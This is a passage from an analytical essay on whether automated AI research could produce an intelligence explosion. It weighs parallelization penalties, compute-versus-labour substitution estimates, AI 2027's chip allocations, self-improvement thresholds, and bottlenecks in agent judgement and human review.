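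*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology in general, and Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress uses 0.7. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for a company that grows from 800 researchers to 4,000, but only 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. The discussion of their essay includes a value of 0.4, described as about the harshest in use and apparently based on studies of software engineering.

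| λ | A thousand copies make as much progress as one copy running |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 178 times as fast |
| 0.7 | 126 times as fast |
| 0.4 | 16 times as fast |
| 0.3 | 8 times as fast |

The low values of λ are hard to believe for small teams. Few people would expect one average researcher working 16 times as fast to match a laboratory with a thousand staff. These values are more plausible for a company that already has thousands of researchers and adds thousands more, so λ probably isn't constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers could share out the most divisible tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder to divide.

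Trammell goes further and argues that at any given time there is a limit on how many researchers can usefully work together. Extra copies beyond that limit add nothing, and only faster copies can help. Better tools for dividing and combining work, such as the software that coordinates teams of agents, would raise the limit, but somebody has to invent them first. If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, Trammell's model gives the same explosive progress as earlier models. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower or doesn't happen.

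Data on human researchers may not carry over to AI. Fields that grow quickly tend to hire less able people, which makes the loss from adding researchers look larger than it is, whereas all copies of a model are equally able. Copies can also start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and records, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over research. However, today's copies think much more alike than people do. Trammell expects developers to fix this eventually, for instance by training copies differently.

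The choice of λ can change a forecast by years. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, Davidson's model reaches full automation in 2040 with its best-guess settings and in 2027 with aggressive ones. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays the first date by five years and the second by two. A low λ therefore slows AI progress, but it makes faster copies more valuable relative to more copies.

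### Three imaginary companies

In a thought experiment, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three companies that can use the same total amount of computing power but have very different amounts of time and staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
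| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, expects NormalCorp to need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of work. He argues that if having fewer and slower researchers holds a company back that much, having more and faster ones should help about as much. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

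Most of the advantage in labour comes from speed. With the essay's exponent of 0.3, 50 times as many researchers would make progress only 3.2 times as fast, while copies that think 50 times as fast would speed it up by the full factor of 50. Together they would make progress 160 times as fast if nothing else held research back. Greenblatt's guess of 20 is much lower, which suggests that he expects the fixed supply of computing power to slow research a great deal.

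The essay also assumes that chips lose no output when copies run faster. It assigns about 10 H100s to a copy at 50 times human speed and a fifth of one to a copy at human speed, so 50 times the speed takes 50 times the hardware. Under that assumption, research gains more from faster copies than from more copies for any λ below 1. Greenblatt says that he is ignoring the savings from running copies more slowly, and the GB200 measurements suggest that those savings are large. But the copies wouldn't have to write tokens at 50 times the speed of human thought, because they work around the clock, which accounts for a factor of three, and pass some easy tasks to weaker and faster models.

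In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader argued that SlowCorp would do badly because it has 625,000 chips per researcher and today's AI research methods aren't designed for that ratio, a problem AutomatedCorp doesn't have. If the field had always had so few researchers per chip, the reader argued, it would have automated more of its experiments and made its training runs much shorter. If so, SlowCorp's poor result in today's world is weak evidence of how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

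Another reader objected that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times, and thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt accepted that the penalty for working in parallel could be severe, but noted that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and more capable. Even at λ = 0.4, the extra workers have about the same effect as a fivefold increase in speed, so duplicated work reduces the factor of 50 only slightly.

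A third reader doubted that thinking longer improves experiment design much, since researchers learn which ideas are promising mainly by running experiments. If so, progress isn't proportional to speed either, and the 50 years inside AutomatedCorp would produce less progress than they seem to.

In a further comment, a reader said the disagreement was about the shape of a tree of discoveries, in which each depends on earlier ones. If the tree is deep and narrow, researchers must make most discoveries in order, and extra copies have little to do. If it is wide, they can pursue many branches at once and work around a slow one. The reader proposed building toy models of such trees. Greenblatt thought it more useful to look at how AI companies divide their research now and at the values economists have found.

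*My Takeaways From AI 2027* makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. It argues that even if adding researchers doesn't help, making the same researchers faster "has to count for something". AI 2027's forecasters also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Their answers don't show how much of that gain would come from the assistants' speed and how much from their number.

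### Experiments with teams of agents

Recent experiments vary how many agents work on a problem and how long they work, rather than how fast they think. Extra time is a fair substitute for extra speed if the agents spend it thinking instead of waiting.

*AIRA_2* (2026) tested a system of AI research agents with one, two, four and eight subagents over 72 hours. It fitted a formula that predicts their average percentile rank from the number of subagents and the hours worked, so that a user with a fixed budget can choose between more subagents and more time. In the formula, each additional subagent or hour adds less than the last, but with enough subagents the percentile rank approaches 100 in any length of time, however short. The formula therefore leaves out steps that must be done one after another, which makes it unsuitable for predicting what thousands of copies could do in a day.

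*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks. On the programming-contest problem AHC014, their average best score was 21% higher. Four agents did no better than one on nanochat-autoresearch, the task closest to real AI research, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. Letting agents communicate raised the result by 13% on one task at the same cost, but slightly lowered it on AHC014.

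The same experiments also suggest a limit to what speed can gain. In the second half of their budget, the parallel agents improved their AHC014 score by only 1.2%. A team that could communicate gained only 1.4% from 30 more proposals per agent. A faster copy would have reached this plateau sooner and then improved little. Clearing the agents' sessions helped them make progress again, and on one task the team that did this finished 15% ahead of the ordinary parallel agents. The agents' accumulated history was part of what held them back, and adding copies or speed does not fix that.

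In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot and tried to find a better way of training it. The agents tested different hypotheses at once and copied or merged each other's successful code without human help. Adding agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a method that usually worked. However, each new agent came with another robot to experiment with, while a developer that adds copies on a fixed stock of chips gets no extra equipment.

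*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) also favours more copies over faster ones, for agents that exchange messages on a forum. None of these results gives a value of λ for the formula, because a 21% higher contest score isn't 21% more progress. It is also hard to tell whether progress slows because agents get in each other's way or because fewer easy improvements remain. To separate these effects, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and recording when new agents begin to repeat each other's work. The nanochat result is a small version of this test, but four agents are far too few to show what 100,000 would do.

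### Running copies at two speeds

A developer can run its copies at different speeds. The project described earlier has 20 days of serial steps and 80 days of divisible work. Suppose the developer has enough chips for ten standard copies, and that a fast copy runs 2.5 times as fast as a standard one but uses as much hardware as five standard copies.

| How the developer uses the chips | Serial steps | Divisible work | Total |
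|---|---|---|---|
| Ten standard copies throughout | 20 days | 8 days | 28 days |
| Two fast copies throughout | 8 days | 16 days | 24 days |
| One fast copy for the serial steps, ten standard copies for the rest | 8 days | 8 days | 16 days |

If the fast copy needed the hardware of all ten standard copies, the mixed plan would still take 16 days, while using fast copies throughout would take 40 days. But the mixed plan requires the developer to know in advance which steps are serial, and to have chips, such as ordinary GPUs, that can switch between running a few fast copies and many slow ones.

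## Would AI researchers run short of experiments before they run short of copies?

AI researchers would probably run short of experiments first if developers can only test new ideas in large training runs. If small tests and careful thought can do the same job, it might be a long time before a shortage of experiments slows research. Two economists have tried to settle the question using data on AI companies' spending, but they reached both answers from the same data.

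### Thinking and testing use the same chips

An AI researcher needs chips to think and more chips to test its ideas, usually by training a model and measuring whether it has improved. Suppose a developer has 100 chips, and each chip can run one AI researcher. A researcher takes a day to work out an idea, and one chip takes nine days to test it. Each idea then uses ten chip-days, so the developer can finish ten ideas a day by giving 10 chips to researchers and 90 to tests. If it gave 50 chips to researchers, they would produce 50 ideas a day, but the other 50 chips could test only five or six of them.

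Now suppose a researcher who spends five days on an idea can design a much smaller test that needs one chip for one day. Each idea then takes six chip-days instead of ten, and most of the chips should run researchers. The difference between the two cases grows when better software lets each researcher run on a tenth of the hardware.

| | Thinking per idea | Testing per idea | Ideas finished per day | Ideas per day if thinking takes a tenth of the hardware |
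|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only large tests work | 1 chip-day | 9 chip-days | 10 | 11 |
| More thought allows smaller tests | 5 chip-days | 1 chip-day | 17 | 67 |

Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a developer that keeps its costs down will use σ percent more computing power per researcher. The usual formula for combining the two is

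**research effort = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.**

Here γ is the weight of experiment compute. More thinking always helps when σ is above 1, because it can replace experiments, but when σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more thinking can't raise. The table shows how much research effort grows when the stock of experiment chips is fixed and γ is one half.

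| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

With ten times the thinking, most values of σ give similar results, but the results differ enormously for the very large numbers of copies that some forecasts assume.

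### How AI 2027 divides the chips

In the compute forecast for AI 2027, Dean expects the leading company to spend far more on experiments than on running its AI researchers.

| Use of the company's computing power | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
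| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The share for research agents stops at 6% because the company would already have plenty of research labour, and more agents would take chips away from their experiments. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

By late 2027, each copy would need about one and a half H100-equivalents to run and would have about nine for its experiments. OpenAI's employees had a similar number each in 2024, when Dean estimates the company had 10,000 chips for experiments and roughly 1,000 employees. But by Dean's convention the copies think 32 times as fast as people, so for each hour's worth of human thought, a copy would have about a thirtieth of the computing power for experiments that an employee had.

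A developer's spending also indicates how much it thinks each input adds. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a developer divides its budget optimally, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage gain from 1% more of that input. If Dean's division is optimal, 1% more experiments would help about six times as much as 1% more research agents.

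The company might not be able to raise its experiment budget this much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Epoch AI defines experiments broadly, as all training that didn't directly shape the weights of a public product, so some of what Dean calls training runs would count as experiments. But if experiments already use most of a developer's research chips, moving chips out of training can't produce the ninefold increase in the experiments' share that Dean projects.

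### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two must be fairly easy to exchange. On logarithmic scales, σ is the slope of this relationship:

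**log(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × log(pay ÷ price of compute) + a constant for each company**

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ = 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. At that value, extra AI researchers would always be useful, even if chips for experiments were scarce.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of calculations, because a test at a realistic scale needs more computing power as models grow. They divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of experiments it could run at the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to staff, because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. Yet the share of spending that went on staff fell, as one would expect if companies needed the experiments and couldn't replace them with people. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative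 value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second estimate relies on a very poorly supported assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This doesn't affect the first estimate as long as the real ratio stayed constant. But the second estimate depends on how many full-sized experiments a company could run, and the assumption gives every company enough research compute for exactly a third of one every year, so the data contain no variation in that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

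The first estimate is less secure than it looks too. These are the results when Whitfill and Wu changed the data or the method:

| Variation | σ, counting compute | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
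| Pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, where research has a ceiling. The margin of error is wide enough that the true value could be slightly above 1, and the estimate for 2020 onwards could also be below 1. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and much of the pay data comes from job adverts and salary websites.

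Whitfill and Wu wanted to know σ so that they could judge whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI researchers improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. Their model also has the parallel exponent λ and a number φ, which is above 1 if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier and below 1 if it makes it harder. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1. But φ > 1 would mean that human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, without growing in number, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

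### Is the ceiling low enough to matter?

A value of σ below 1 guarantees a ceiling, but the ceiling might be so high that it has little effect at first. Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling, using an estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. It concluded that with this value, a software explosion would fizzle out before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

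Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note. He calculates that if the manufacturing figure applied to AI research, AI software progress could reach at most about six times its present speed. With estimates from other parts of the economy, the limit ranges from 2 to 100 times the present speed.

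Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers and partly on what a low limit would imply. A limit of six, for example, would mean that trillions of the best possible researchers, thinking at any speed, could improve algorithms only six times as fast as today's staff. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, choose better ideas and optimise every part of the software, and most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

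The manufacturing studies also cover a narrow range. They typically compare workplaces or years in which the ratio of labour to capital differs about twofold, while an explosion would multiply the amount of thinking many thousands of times. They measure the effect of more workers, but not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

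He also argues that σ tends to be higher over longer periods, because firms reorganise to use whichever input has become plentiful. Human firms take years or decades to do this, but fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. As an extreme example, he says that enough AI researchers could replace experiments altogether by working through a neural network's calculations in their heads. This shows that thought can in principle replace computation, but it would waste a developer's chips, since the researchers would use far more of them than the experiment they replaced.

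Davidson also argues that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. AI systems have already made some improvements of this kind. AlphaEvolve, an agent built by Google DeepMind, cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made several changes on its own that get more output from the same hardware.

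A sceptic can answer that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that greater efficiency doesn't let them run more of these, because the largest models grow to use whatever computing power is available. Davidson points out that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total stock of chips, yet algorithms have kept improving.

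This answer is weaker than it seems because companies were training ever larger models over the same ten years, and some algorithmic improvements only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that improvements raised the efficiency of pretraining, the main stage of training, about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers might still find better algorithms but lack training runs large enough to benefit from them.

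Davidson lists his arguments roughly from least to most important, and the last is that some routes to better AI don't need compute-heavy experiments. Developers might extrapolate from small tests, design much better ones, or improve the software that helps a model carry out long tasks. A compute shortage would have to block every such route to stop an explosion. But Davidson doesn't show that any of them would improve AI enough to cause one.

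The ceiling also depends heavily on γ, the weight on compute, which Davidson sets at one half and treats as less important. If an input's weight matches its share of spending, γ should probably be higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models goes on researchers' pay. If the rest is compute, γ is two thirds, and the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 times the present speed to about 8. But developers may have more chips than their staff can use well, because they can rent hardware faster than they can hire good researchers. The true weight of compute would then be lower and the ceiling higher.

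Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute probably won't matter much early in a software explosion but could stop it later. An explosion here means that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows at least 100,000-fold in less than a year on the same hardware. He puts the chance of this at 10 to 40%. By his formula, though, the effect of the shortage isn't negligible even early on. With 1,000 times as much thinking as today, research is about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1.

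Another objection is that if AI researchers need fewer experiments than people only because they are cleverer, an intelligence explosion can't begin until AI is past human level. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the scenario's forecasters accept part of this but expect many small savings to compound and produce superintelligence within about a year.

### Whether progress could sustain itself

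A developer could have enough experiments and still see no lasting acceleration, because improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be to overcome this. They multiply three quantities, and progress keeps accelerating with the same staff and hardware if

**return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.**

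Here capability is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity is about 1. The third is about 6.5, according to Epoch AI's data. The second must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

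Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

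Even 9% is probably too high an average. It comes from the staff's own impressions, and people's work is only part of what goes into research, so research as a whole would gain less. METR found that technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. But the benefit of each additional point may be rising, so the current figure could be higher than the average over the whole period.

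The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted, not just pretraining. That figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The growth of AI labour inside companies raises the threshold, since faster-growing research inputs imply a lower return to each. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

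A second method in the same study gives a much lower figure. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which measures how well greater capability can substitute for more copies. A developer would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running copies to reach the 15% threshold. In AI 2027, research agents use 7% of the chips for research and training in late 2027, so each point of capability would add only 1 or 2%, yet the scenario has progress exploding at that time. The method may be too pessimistic, because it treats a cleverer researcher as a larger number of ordinary ones and ignores any ability to learn more from each experiment. The range of 0.15 to 0.3 also comes from a 2023 study of older models.

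Even in theory, self-sustaining acceleration can continue without ever reaching infinite speed. Ord describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date, and the time experiments take makes this milder kind more likely.

None of these calculations finds the best way to divide chips between running AI copies and running experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, leaves that question for future work.

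### What developers' own agents are doing

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI doesn't give the share, but it must have started at 1% or less. Token use by agents throughout the company grew about 22-fold. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't measure research progress.

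This is compatible with the shift towards experiments in AI 2027, although it looks like the opposite. Agents had only just become useful enough to run in large numbers, and even in AI 2027 their share grows sixfold before it levels off.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it was running roughly 30,000 agents at a time. It also reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Those percentages came from ratings by Claude models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

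Thirty thousand agents would occupy about 27,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025, if each needed four times as much hardware as an agent running Kimi K2.6. With the 6% share in AI 2027, the company could have run about 80,000. So a lack of chips to run copies probably didn't keep the number at 30,000. Anthropic may have preferred to use the chips for experiments or customers, or it may not have had enough useful work for more agents.

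### Judgement and human review

More chips would relieve a shortage of experiments, but they wouldn't help if people couldn't check the agents' work quickly enough. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the amount of code its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If people read all of it as carefully as before, each engineer would have about eight times as much to review. Running more agents would only add to the code waiting for review, unless other AI systems could take over the checking and people trusted the result.

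Agents can also lack the judgement to produce research worth keeping. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but neither failure was due to an inability to build or run the experiments.

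AI's judgement about research appears to be improving. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Such comparisons cover single decisions, which are easier to score than a whole project.

A developer can seem short of chips because its agents choose experiments poorly. A researcher who picks a good idea one time in ten needs ten experiments on average to find one, while a researcher who picks well half the time needs two. If agents improved that much, the same chips would yield five times as many useful results, so a developer whose agents are waiting for experiments might gain as much from better agents as from new hardware.

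The most direct way to tell these limits apart would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest but consider expensive. A cheaper version would vary only the number of AI researchers. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling only the researchers would add almost nothing, but doubling computing power as well would add a lot, experiments are the bottleneck. If doubling both would add little, the problem is more likely to be judgement or review.
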